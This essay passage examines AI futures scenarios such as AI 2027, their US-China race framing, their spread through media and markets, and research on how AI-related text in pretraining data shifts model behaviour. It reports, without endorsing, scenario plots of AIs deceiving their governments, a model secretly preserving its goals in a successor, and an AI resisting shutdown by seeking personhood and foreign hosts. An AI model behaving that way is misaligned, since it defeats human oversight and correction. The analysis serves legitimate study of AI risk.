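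He expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a country with a lead of two or three years would be as far ahead as the coalition was. If AI improves itself very quickly, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that a superintelligent AI could find submarines and mobile launchers and shoot down any remaining missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report two objections. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence, and other analysts think spies would soon wipe out any lead. Aschenbrenner partly agrees about the spies. He says security at American AI companies is so poor that China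 could easily steal their key algorithms, so the decisive lead he describes depends on security the companies lacked when he wrote.

In *AI 2027*, the main argument for keeping Agent-4 running is that DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. But in the race ending, neither government wins, because neither controls its own AI. Aschenbrenner is mostly worried about who wins the race, whereas the race ending describes how both sides could lose it. The two works therefore support opposite advice, even though both involve the same two countries.

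### Everyone else in AI 2027

OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the British government knows nothing about the systems OpenBrain uses internally. The European Union is equally far behind. In August 2027 the White House gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to Agent-3, and two months later they learn about Agent-4 from the newspapers. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join in. India appears in the main story only at these summits, which achieve nothing.

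Africa, South America and the Middle East share one sentence, in the slowdown ending, where they "watch uneasily, recognizing their growing irrelevance in global affairs." More than two billion people live in these regions. The Gulf states, which have money to invest in AI, have no separate role. Later in that ending, basic incomes and foreign aid end poverty in developing countries, so people there benefit from decisions that others make.

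Taiwan matters a great deal to the plot because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips, although the main story covers what Washington and Beijing might do to Taiwan but not what Taiwan's government does.

In the scenario's own figures, countries other than the United States and China together have more computing power for AI than China does. In August 2027 the United States has 70% of the world's total, China has 10%, and the remaining 20% is spread over many countries. Governments would find it much harder to pool computing power across borders than China does at home, but if they managed to pool half of that 20%, they would equal China. The main story doesn't consider this possibility, perhaps because a third power would make the plot much harder to follow.

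The scenario gives ordinary Americans a larger role than it gives most foreigners. In July 2027, 25% of them approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. In the race ending, most want to negotiate with China, but the President refuses. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down for two reasons, public pressure and its members' own fears. Later in that ending, OpenBrain releases to the public a superhuman AI that it has secretly instructed to make people feel better about AI. In 2030, Chinese citizens protest for democracy, and their government falls in a coup that American and Chinese AI systems have planned for years.

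### Futures written in other languages

Both works are in English. A scenario published only in Chinese, Hindi, Swahili or Portuguese can't reach someone who reads only English, however popular it is at home. The absence of such scenarios from English-language debate doesn't show that people in China, India, Africa or Latin America haven't written about the future of AI, or that they expect the same two-power contest. Finding out what they have written and what they expect would require a separate search in each language.

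Stories also change when they are reported in another language. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined news sites, video platforms, forums and blogs, mainly from 4 to 7 April 2025. Many of the reports left out China, DeepCent and the race with the United States, and focused on how AI might reach and pass human ability. Others toned down or removed the Chinese spying and the AI's betrayal.

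This filter on circulation removed a dramatic element instead of favouring it. Editors may have been wary of the censors or found the technology more interesting than the politics, but four days of coverage is too little to tell which.

### Where AI is built and where its effects fall

The best defence of the two-power framing is that very few countries can build the most advanced AI. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the United States and China together have 80% of the world's computing power for AI, and the American share is seven times China's. The scenario also puts China's domestically made chips about three years behind Taiwan's best.

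These are *AI 2027*'s own estimates, but they conflict with Aschenbrenner's expectation that electricity and construction would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. Those limits would have favoured China, which in a decade had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. In *AI 2027*, China's main site has enough power by mid-2026 for the world's largest single cluster of AI chips, but it is at least a year away from getting the chips to fill it. If that is right, "two powers" may exaggerate China's position as well as leave out everyone else's.

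Countries with little computing power still matter, because AI can affect people far from where it is built. A call-centre worker in Nairobi could lose her job to an AI trained in the United States, and Kenya's government would decide what help she gets. A scenario that covers only the countries building AI can therefore miss most of what happens to people, even if it is right about the technology.

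Other countries could also affect the builders. Max Harms, in his review for MIRI, suggests that an AI threatened with shutdown might campaign to be recognised as a person. He thinks countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia would happily host it in return for help with their economies and international standing. If the United States and China both paused, he expects people who wanted faster progress to take the models abroad and start again. He concludes that only a global moratorium would be likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

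If Harms is right, a deal between two governments can fail because of a third that never signed it. Rendall and colleagues give another reason to think so, since they expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They also cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, but this is weak evidence because the count includes small projects that could never have competed with the leaders.

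Governments outside the United States and China have already regulated AI. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, so American and Chinese developers that do so have to follow it too. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, the law focuses on present harms rather than speculative future ones. It would do less to constrain the events of *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only inside the company.

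### Is China racing?

Aschenbrenner writes about what will happen once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and *AI 2027* has a chapter called "China Wakes Up". In that chapter, hawks in the Chinese leader's party persuade him to commit fully to AI, although he has long distrusted software companies and preferred factories.

Harms doubts that countries wake up to AI this suddenly. He argues that most people change their minds gradually unless something dramatic happens, and that even ChatGPT only convinced most of them that AI was probably important. He thinks China generally likes to be a "fast follower", staying slightly behind and copying what works. He also doubts that China would sacrifice valuable spies to steal a model's weights early in 2027.

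But he doesn't expect China to be weak. If it does centralise its research, he wouldn't be surprised to see it level with the United States or ahead by August 2027, with better algorithms making up for fewer chips. According to the *AI 2027* team's round-up of reactions, so many others doubted that America would stay ahead that the team planned a separate post to defend the prediction.

Harms doubts that there will be a single American leader because ideas spread when researchers change employers or talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. He points out that OpenAI was once clearly in front and no longer is. He accepts that there is a race and expects fiercer competition than in *AI 2027*, but he criticizes the scenario's neat line-up of one American leader and one Chinese pursuer.

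Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, rejects more of the framing. Rendall and colleagues quote his 2026 chapter *The most dangerous fiction*, which calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." A longer passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story circulate almost entirely in the West. It adds that many of the people who tell the story stand to gain investment, looser regulation or influence, and that the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

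Rendall and colleagues compared the story of a race with China's behaviour and found neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They say China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. Two of the three researchers had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no such race was under way, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent findings.

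Some evidence points the other way. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) notes China's ambition to be the "world leader in AI" by 2030. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a trillion-yuan investment by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

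A country can spend heavily to lead the world in AI because it wants better factories, cheaper medicine or more exports, without trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. The public evidence fits this kind of competition better than an all-out race, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim about superintelligence looks sound, though calling the whole rivalry a fiction would go too far. China could also have a secret programme, which public statements would be unlikely to reveal.

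American policy hasn't consistently followed the race story either. In April 2025, the *AI 2027* team cited the government's decision to stop the chipmaker Nvidia from selling its H20 chips to China as a sign that the government could take good advice. In *AI 2027* the controls only get tighter, but the government has since loosened its actual controls repeatedly and has allowed sales of the H200 under certain conditions.

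### Could race stories start a race?

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race becomes widely accepted. Scholars of international relations call the underlying problem a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself lead another to feel less safe and respond in kind. AI makes the problem worse because it is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments must guess more about each other.

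A small example shows how a story could tip the balance. These invented numbers are the value to one country of each combination of choices:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 8 | 4 |

Both countries do best if both hold back. Suppose a government thinks the other country will race with probability *q*. Holding back is worth 10(1 − *q*) on average, and racing is worth 8(1 − *q*) + 4*q*, so racing is the better choice when *q* is above one-third. A government that puts the probability at 20% should hold back, and one that puts it at 40% should race. If a widely believed story raises both governments' estimates from 20% to 40%, both will race, and the story will have become true although neither government wanted a race.

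That result depends on how much a country gains by racing alone. If that payoff were 12 instead of 8, racing would be the better choice for any value of *q*, and stories about the other side's intentions would make no difference. Aschenbrenner values an American victory very highly, partly because he thinks a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues value it much less, because the winner might lose control of its AI. A story can therefore encourage a race by making the rival look more determined or by making victory look more valuable, and Aschenbrenner's chapter does both.

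American officials and companies describe AI development as a race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the government's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. *Against racing to AGI* reports that OpenAI has opposed rules on using copyrighted material by arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that race stories also help justify huge investments such as Stargate, a $500 billion project that President Trump endorsed.

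Large investments can keep a race going after people stop believing in it. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a "lock-in" effect that Bareis and Katzenbach found in the government AI strategies they compared. Once a government has spent money and made promises, it needs a return on the money and has to deliver what it promised.

It is much harder to show that published scenarios caused any of this. Race rhetoric was already a concern six years before *Situational Awareness*: *The Ethics of AI Ethics* cites a warning about it that Ó hÉigeartaigh and a colleague published in 2018. Politicians who already want to compete with China may simply find the stories useful. Chinese officials can also infer American intentions from the title of the US government's plan, without reading a scenario.

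In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs on each side tell their own military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both countries then arm, and the story comes true. Kokotajlo and his co-authors clearly meant this as a warning.

Harms considers the worry that such a text could still help bring about the future it describes. He agrees that people must not assume that they have to race or that binding agreements are impossible. But he thinks forecasters should say what they believe, and that people will stop racing only when they all understand why it is a bad strategy. He thinks *AI 2027* helps them understand this, because in it both countries race and almost everybody dies. In the example above, that lesson would lower the value of racing alone. But only readers who take in the ending will learn it. A reader who remembers only that China is two months behind has learned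 the argument that persuaded six of the ten committee members to keep going.

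## How dramatic scenarios spread through media, markets, politics and training data

The people who pass a scenario on can favour drama even if its author doesn't, so circulation is a separate filter from writing. Some figures are available on the spread of two scenarios, *AI 2027* and an essay about the economy from Citrini Research, a small investment-research firm.

### AI 2027 and its second-hand audience

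Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks of its publication, according to its authors, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also went on the *New York Times* technology podcast *Hard Fork* and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show. Members of the team gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. One YouTuber went through the scenario page by page and drew 575 comments. A San Francisco bar holding an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour" showed a version of the website with an anime girl dancing in front of its information panel.

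These figures don't show how many people read the text. Some of the million visitors must have left after a paragraph. Many people who watched a recap never opened the site, so they got the plot without the footnotes about the authors' later median dates.

Headlines shorten a scenario even more. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo. The transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), also carries the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", though Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was by then 2028.

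Axios' *First look* (2026) names Vice President JD Vance as a reader of AI 2027. Vance said in a later interview with Douthat that he had read it but had not listened to the episode with Kokotajlo. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected that people were taking a work of fiction too seriously. His article *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* reports that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, later complained when Kokotajlo moved his forecasts to later dates.

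Vance's remark shows that the text reached him, and one reader in the White House may matter more than 100,000 visitors to a website. The remark doesn't show that the text changed any policy.

### An imagined crash in 2028

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* appeared online on Sunday 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In its scenario, American unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

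In this story the economy fails because AI works so well. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut staff too. People's AI assistants always search for the cheapest deal, which ruins businesses that rely on customers' habits. The food-delivery company DoorDash loses customers and drivers to dozens of cheap rivals, and Mastercard loses fees as assistants find cheaper ways to pay. Lenders can no longer rely on professionals who had looked like safe borrowers to repay their mortgages.

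The authors called this "a scenario, not a prediction" and said they wrote it because few people had explored the possibility. They therefore chose it for its usefulness to investors rather than its probability. They ended by reminding readers that it was still February 2026, that shares were near record highs and that the downward spiral had not begun.

By Tuesday the essay had more than 22 million views on the social network X, according to FXStreet's *Citrini’s AI doom report sees software, payment stocks tumble* (2026). Another AI warning that month, an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer, had 85 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Shumer told office workers to be afraid and compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached most Americans. Views on X can't be compared directly with visits to the *AI 2027* website, since a post can count as viewed when someone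 scrolls past it.

### Did the essay move the market?

On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1%, and several companies in the essay did much worse:

| Share | Fall on 23 February | Role in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13% | Not singled out |
| KKR, an investment firm | 9% | Named |
| American Express | 7% | Named |
| Mastercard | 6% | Named |
| DoorDash | At least 6% | Named |
| Uber | More than 4% | Named |

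IBM's fall that Monday, its biggest in one day since 2000, can also be explained by Anthropic's announcement the same day that its programming tool could help modernise software written in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. Vlastelica and Ford, in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade as IBM drops most in 25 years*, listed three triggers for the day's losses: first the essay, then the COBOL announcement, and then a warning from the writer Nassim Taleb that software companies might go bankrupt.

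Other reports cited additional causes. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) mentioned President Trump's new tariffs before it mentioned AI. *Stock Market Update* noted that firms like KKR were already under pressure because a competitor, Blue Owl Capital, had restricted withdrawals the week before.

Reporters who did connect the losses to the essay mostly hedged. FXStreet wrote that people had "partially blamed" it. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the essay might have played a role, but warned that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day. Literary Hub was bolder, stating in its headline that the stock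 market had lost $200 billion over a short story.

The best evidence that the essay mattered is the pattern of losses. Mastercard fell about five percentage points more than the market, and delivery apps and credit cards have little in common apart from being in the essay. According to Digit, CNBC also reported that people on Wall Street trading floors were citing it. But IBM, which wasn't prominent in the essay, fell furthest and helped pull down the Dow Jones index, so part of the 800-point fall that Krugman mentions had a different cause.

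An event study could separate these causes better. Researchers would estimate how each share normally moves with the market, measure how far it departed from that pattern on the Monday, and compare the named companies with similar ones that the essay left out. Prices from the first minutes of trading would also help, because the essay came out while American exchanges were closed and the COBOL announcement came on the Monday.

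Even if the essay did cause some of the losses, investors needn't have believed it. Suppose they had given a company a 5% chance of losing 60% of its value, and the essay raised that to 15%. The company's expected value would fall by about 6%, even though they still thought the loss was unlikely. Investors have to price in improbable outcomes with very large consequences, so a scenario can move prices without persuading anyone that it is likely.

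The claim that a story crashed the market is itself the kind of story people share. A headline attributing the fall in shares to tariffs, a COBOL announcement and general nerves would probably be more accurate than Literary Hub's, but few people would forward it.

### The rebuttal

The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) replied on 24 February with *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* by Frank Flight. He copied Citrini's opening but used real figures. Unemployment was 4.28%, and job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. Surveys showed no surge in the share of people using AI at work every day.

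Flight also disputed the mechanism, arguing that AI may improve itself quickly but companies adopt new technology slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the most useful applications run out. He said replacing office workers would take far more computing power than the world was using. That demand would raise the price of computing, and companies would stop replacing workers wherever AI cost more.

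His main economic objection was that somebody has to buy whatever the economy produces. If output rises while wages fall, profits, investment, government spending or exports must make up the difference. Citrini's story requires AI to do nearly all the work, governments to do little about it, and the owners of AI to neither spend nor invest enough of their gains.

The jobs figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Citrini had said the spiral had not started. The argument about demand is much stronger, and Krugman made a similar one. He couldn't think of a case in which technology had caused a crisis by wiping out an industry. He could see it happening only if the people and firms that lost out were deep in debt and had to cut their spending sharply. Citrini's story includes bad loans to software companies and doubtful mortgages, but Krugman saw no evidence that debts were large enough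 to have this effect.

Neither objection rules out a milder version of the story. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause", a period in the industrial revolution when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Something similar could happen with AI without a crash. It would hurt many people for a long time but be harder to turn into a memo about a market crisis.

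An undramatic argument can spread well as a rebuttal to a dramatic one. Flight's case for slow change probably reached a larger audience because Citrini's essay had come first. Flight borrowed the essay's title and format, and *Fortune* covered his reply as a demolition.

### Experiments on what people click and share

The two cases can't show whether calmer versions of the essays would have spread less. Experiments on headlines provide better evidence, because they change the wording and keep the story the same.

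The largest set comes from Upworthy, an American website famous for headlines people found hard to resist. Its editors wrote several headlines for each story and showed them to visitors at random. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained records of 22,743 of these trials. Using filters they had fixed in advance, they kept 12,448 trials with 53,699 headlines, which people saw 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times. They took their lists of positive and negative words from a standard dictionary of emotional language.

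For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word increased the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word reduced it by 1.0%. The difference was much larger than average in one trial, where 0.65% of the people who saw a headline with the words "fake" and "ridiculous" clicked on it, compared with 0.41% for a headline about the same story with "favorite" and "laughed".

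The 2.3% is a relative increase. If 100,000 people see a headline with the average click rate of 1.39%, about 1,390 click, and one more negative word brings in another 32. In the worked example of 1,000 futures, readers were 2.5 times as likely to pass on a dramatic future as another kind. A headline would need about 40 extra negative words to multiply its clicks by 2.5, and few headlines have room for that many.

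Small preferences can have larger effects when readers recruit other readers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reader of a text brings in 0.95 new readers on average. Each initial reader then leads to 1 / (1 − 0.95), or 20, readers in total. If a darker version is 2.3% more likely to be passed on, each reader brings in about 0.972 others, and the total rises to about 36, an increase of almost 80%. The effect is much smaller for texts that few people share.

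That example assumes that people both click on and share negative texts more. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* supports this for news and warns that such sharing would give journalists a reason to write more negative articles. If so, the filter on circulation also affects what people write later.

But writers don't always supply what readers click on. Upworthy's headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones (2.83% of all words against 2.62%), although negative words drew more clicks. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* cites evidence that positive feelings are also more common than negative ones on Twitter, and that bad news makes a stronger impression.

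Being negative is also different from being dramatic. A future in which AI cures every disease is dramatic and full of positive words, while a slow decline in wages is negative and dull. Upworthy's trials show that gloomy wording gets a small advantage on one website, but they are little evidence of whether readers prefer a fast takeoff to a slow one. Researchers could test that directly by showing people the same AI scenario with different timetables or endings and recording how many finish and share it.

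The *AI 2027* website is already close to such an experiment. Readers choose between the race and slowdown endings, so its visitor records could show which ending more people open first. Randomizing the order of the two links would keep their position from biasing the result.

### Why two successes can't measure the filter

To measure how strongly circulation favours drama, we need to know how many dramatic and undramatic scenarios failed to spread. Suppose two dramatic scenarios and one undramatic one became famous. If people had published 100 dramatic scenarios and 50 undramatic ones, both kinds would have had a 2% chance of becoming famous, so circulation would not have favoured either. If they had published 500 undramatic scenarios instead of 50, the same three would be famous, but a dramatic scenario would have been ten times as likely to become famous as an undramatic one (2% compared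 with 0.2%).

A fair comparison would start from a list that someone drew up without knowing which texts had succeeded, such as every AI scenario published in English in 2025. Raters who didn't know the audience figures would score how dramatic each scenario was. Researchers would then measure every scenario's audience in the same way, such as by visits in the first month. Counting only famous texts would waste most of this information, because even several hundred scenarios might include only a handful of successes.

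They would also have to allow for other reasons a text spreads, such as the writer's reputation. Kokotajlo and Alexander were already well known before *AI 2027*. Bloomberg's reporters called Citrini "little known", but Lichtenberg says it was the top finance newsletter on Substack, after spotting promising AI and weight-loss investments early. Even a dull essay from either group might have spread further than a dramatic one by an unknown writer.

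Dramatic scenarios also spread more easily when people are already anxious. Krugman compares the reaction to Citrini with the reaction to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which he says frightened thousands of Americans who were already worried about the Depression and the approach of war. Investors were also nervous in February 2026. Fears about AI had been hitting one industry after another for weeks, and the Supreme Court had just ruled against many of Trump's tariffs.

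Comparing works by the same authors would remove some of these differences. Alap Shah, who suggested the idea for Citrini's essay, wrote two companion pieces for the same series. If they attracted far fewer readers, the subject or date probably wouldn't explain the gap, though Citrini's name might. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which governments slow AI down, could be a calmer comparison for *AI 2027*. However, the group was famous by then and gave Axios the story first, so a large audience wouldn't prove that calm scenarios spread just as easily.

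The essay *AI as Normal Technology* also reached a wide audience, which shows that an account of AI's future can become well known without being dramatic.

### Language models as an audience

AI scenarios also end up in the training data of language models, because companies train these models on huge collections of web pages. In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. If many of the pages describe AI systems that lie and seize power, a model might learn that AIs behave this way, and then do the same when someone tells it that it is an AI.

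*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

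The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one situation, based on Agent-4's plan for its successor in AI 2027, the model chooses between designing a successor that follows its developers' goals and designing one that secretly keeps the model's own. The training text included artificial documents matching some of the situations, but none matching a second set based on textbooks.

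| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. Adding these documents also worked better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is because the added documents often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas a model trained on almost no text about AI has no examples of that choice.

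The bad examples had a weaker effect in this comparison. They raised the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, which is about what random guessing between two options would produce. But when the researchers added such documents only in the last 1% of training, misaligned choices rose to about 74% on the matched questions and 68% on the textbook ones.

Before releasing models, companies train them further to make them helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this, then told each model to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the matched questions, the model with ordinary training made misaligned choices 34% of the time, and the one given good examples did so 9% of the time. The model that had read about badly behaved AI throughout its training also did better than the ordinary one, at 21%, possibly because a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train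 out of it. But a model that had seen the bad examples only at the end of pretraining made misaligned choices 43% of the time.

These results show that text about AI can change how a small model answers questions about what an AI should do. They don't show that *AI 2027* or any other published scenario has made a model more dangerous. The researchers used *AI 2027* to write questions and didn't measure its effect as training text. They also used a lot of documents, about 2,800 of each kind for every matched question. It would take 100,000 copies of a 50,000-token scenario to equal the 5 billion tokens of artificial text they added to the main stage of pretraining.

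Removing discussion of AI doesn't isolate the effect of scenarios either. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including ordinary discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines. Any of that material could account for the fall from 45% to 31%.

The form of the text may also matter. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction about good AI, including classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. This worked much less well than adding short documents that described an AI's choice directly. They think this may be because so much of a story is plot and scenery, or because the short documents were more like the test. If plot and scenery also weaken the effect of stories about bad AI, scenarios may influence models less than plain technical discussions of the same dangers do.

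The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and they answered multiple-choice questions instead of taking actions. The researchers trained each version only once and did not use the reinforcement learning that leading companies rely on. Whether the effect is larger or smaller in the most capable models is unknown.

Writers who worry about influencing future models needn't stop describing disasters. The experiment suggests that adding clear accounts of AI behaving well under pressure would do more good than removing accounts of disasters. The added accounts might not need many readers, because software that collects training data can pick up web pages that hardly anyone has visited. Popular scenarios still have an advantage, since people quote, summarise and argue about them on many other pages. To measure their effect, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one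 with the best-known scenarios and the commentary on them and one without.

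## Whether writing mostly about extreme outcomes is justified

People who write mainly about extreme outcomes can defend the choice without claiming that those outcomes are likely. Their best argument has five premises:

1. Extreme outcomes account for most of the expected loss from AI (the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability).
2. People neglect extreme outcomes unless somebody draws attention to them.
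3. Foresight can make extreme outcomes less likely.
4. A concrete story helps people prepare.
5. Readers won't mistake the attention an outcome gets for its probability.

If all five are true, a set of scenarios could be badly skewed as a forecast and still be the right set to publish. The argument's weakest assumptions are about readers.

### Where the expected loss lies

The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, calls this a basic rule of safety and complains that even the journal *Nature* overlooked it when it told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that might wipe out humanity.

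Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 and a 60% chance of causing a loss of 10. The expected loss is 50 from the extreme outcome and 6 from the ordinary one. The extreme outcome is a twelfth as likely but accounts for 89% of the total expected loss.

Critics of such reasoning call it "Pascal's mugging", because it would let anyone justify any demand by describing a big enough disaster, however improbable. Price finds the objection reasonable in general, but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That depends on who is asked. In the example, the extreme outcome has the larger expected loss only if its probability is above 0.6%. The median AI researcher gave 5% in 2023, which is well above that, but the superforecasters gave 0.38%, which is below it and makes the expected loss only 3.8.

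Bostrom would say that 1,000 is far too low, since extinction would also prevent all later generations from living. Anyone who counts those generations will accept the premise at almost any probability of extinction, but then Pascal's mugging becomes a problem again.

Even if the premise is true, Price's rule only covers when to take a risk seriously. It doesn't imply that people should spend most of their attention on that risk, and Price himself wants researchers to study short-term and long-term risks together.

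Some authors would also object to calling these "tail" outcomes, meaning improbable ones with very large consequences. The AI Futures Project says it does not expect humans to keep effective control if the race to superintelligence continues. Its members regard catastrophe as a likely result of racing, so they can defend a story about it as a forecast. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster, from any cause, below 25%. He added that the subject would deserve very serious attention even at about 1%. This argument from stakes matters most to people whose estimates are closer to 1%.

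### Neglect, and the value of a tenth scenario

Bostrom also complained that scholars had studied the life-habits of the dung fly more than existential risks. He thought this was partly because the worst risks came from technologies that did not exist yet, and partly because people dislike thinking about depressing subjects. Protection against extinction also benefits everyone, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it.

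The complaint that existential risk gets too little attention is out of date for AI stories. *AI 2027* found a huge audience, and in 2023 the president of the European Commission warned the European Parliament about extinction from AI. Academic work has grown too, though it is still limited. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases in September 2024 and identified 81 peer-reviewed papers that dealt mainly with existential risk from AI. Efforts to prevent a catastrophe may also be short of money and staff, but another story about catastrophe won't necessarily bring in more of either.

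The value of one more scenario depends on how many similar ones already exist. Suppose the first scenario on a subject cuts the expected loss by 2%, because it alerts people to dangers they had missed, while the tenth cuts it by only 0.1%, because it mostly repeats the others:

| Scenario | Expected loss | Reduction | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First extreme scenario | 50 | 2% | 1.00 |
| Tenth extreme scenario | 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
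| First ordinary scenario | 6 | 2% | 0.12 |

If no scenarios exist yet, an author should write about the extreme outcome. Once there are nine extreme scenarios, the first scenario about an ordinary outcome is worth more than twice as much as a tenth extreme one. An author therefore can't choose which outcome to write about next by total stakes alone.

If each scenario is about 72% as useful as the previous one of the same kind, the best set of ten has eight extreme scenarios and two ordinary ones. If authors copy one another so much that each is only a third as useful as the last, the best set has six extreme scenarios and four ordinary ones. With these numbers, it makes sense to write mostly, but not only, about extreme outcomes.

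An extreme scenario can also describe a neglected route to catastrophe. Suppose one such route accounts for 10, a fifth of the extreme expected loss. The first scenario about it avoids a loss of 0.2, more than the tenth scenario about a familiar catastrophe or the first about an ordinary future. Such routes probably exist, since most of the catastrophes researchers listed under "other" in Clarke's 2020 survey had no public write-up.

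The argument from stakes therefore gives no special support to the usual plot. A slow loss of control can be as bad as a fast one, and another story about an American company with a Chinese rival adds little to those already written. One scholar interviewed by Chubb and colleagues said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because books on it have vivid stories, but that this doesn't make it "where the greatest risk lies".

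### Can foresight reduce the risk?

People usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, but nobody can learn from human extinction after it happens. Bostrom concludes that people have to think ahead, and notes that some precautions, such as tracking asteroids that might hit the Earth, are fairly cheap. He also notes that foresight can fail, as when people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and it happened anyway.

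Bareis and colleagues doubt that anyone can foresee an AI catastrophe well enough to prepare for it. They think nobody can prove or disprove claims about uncontrollable AI, only judge how plausible they are. They also found that the 81 papers seldom considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. If the papers leave out that much, precautions based on them could easily be the wrong ones.

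People can prepare without knowing which story will come true. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break a catastrophe into steps. For example, an AI system does something harmful, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and they fail to recover. Each step needs its own evidence, and blocking an essential step makes that route to catastrophe less likely. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate the probability of extinction, and they warn that extreme possibilities "should not be confused with established forecasts".

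Some of these barriers would also help in much milder futures. A power company that can run its grid without AI is better protected against both a hostile AI and a faulty software update. Foresight can probably reduce extreme risks, but studying many routes to them is likely to help more than retelling one in greater detail.

### Do stories help people prepare?

The AI Futures Project points out that pandemic planners, and defence planners preparing for a war over Taiwan, already use detailed scenarios. These planners' exercises involve people who may have to act in a real crisis. Published AI scenarios also reach a much wider public, and describing extreme risks may be a poor way to get the public to act.

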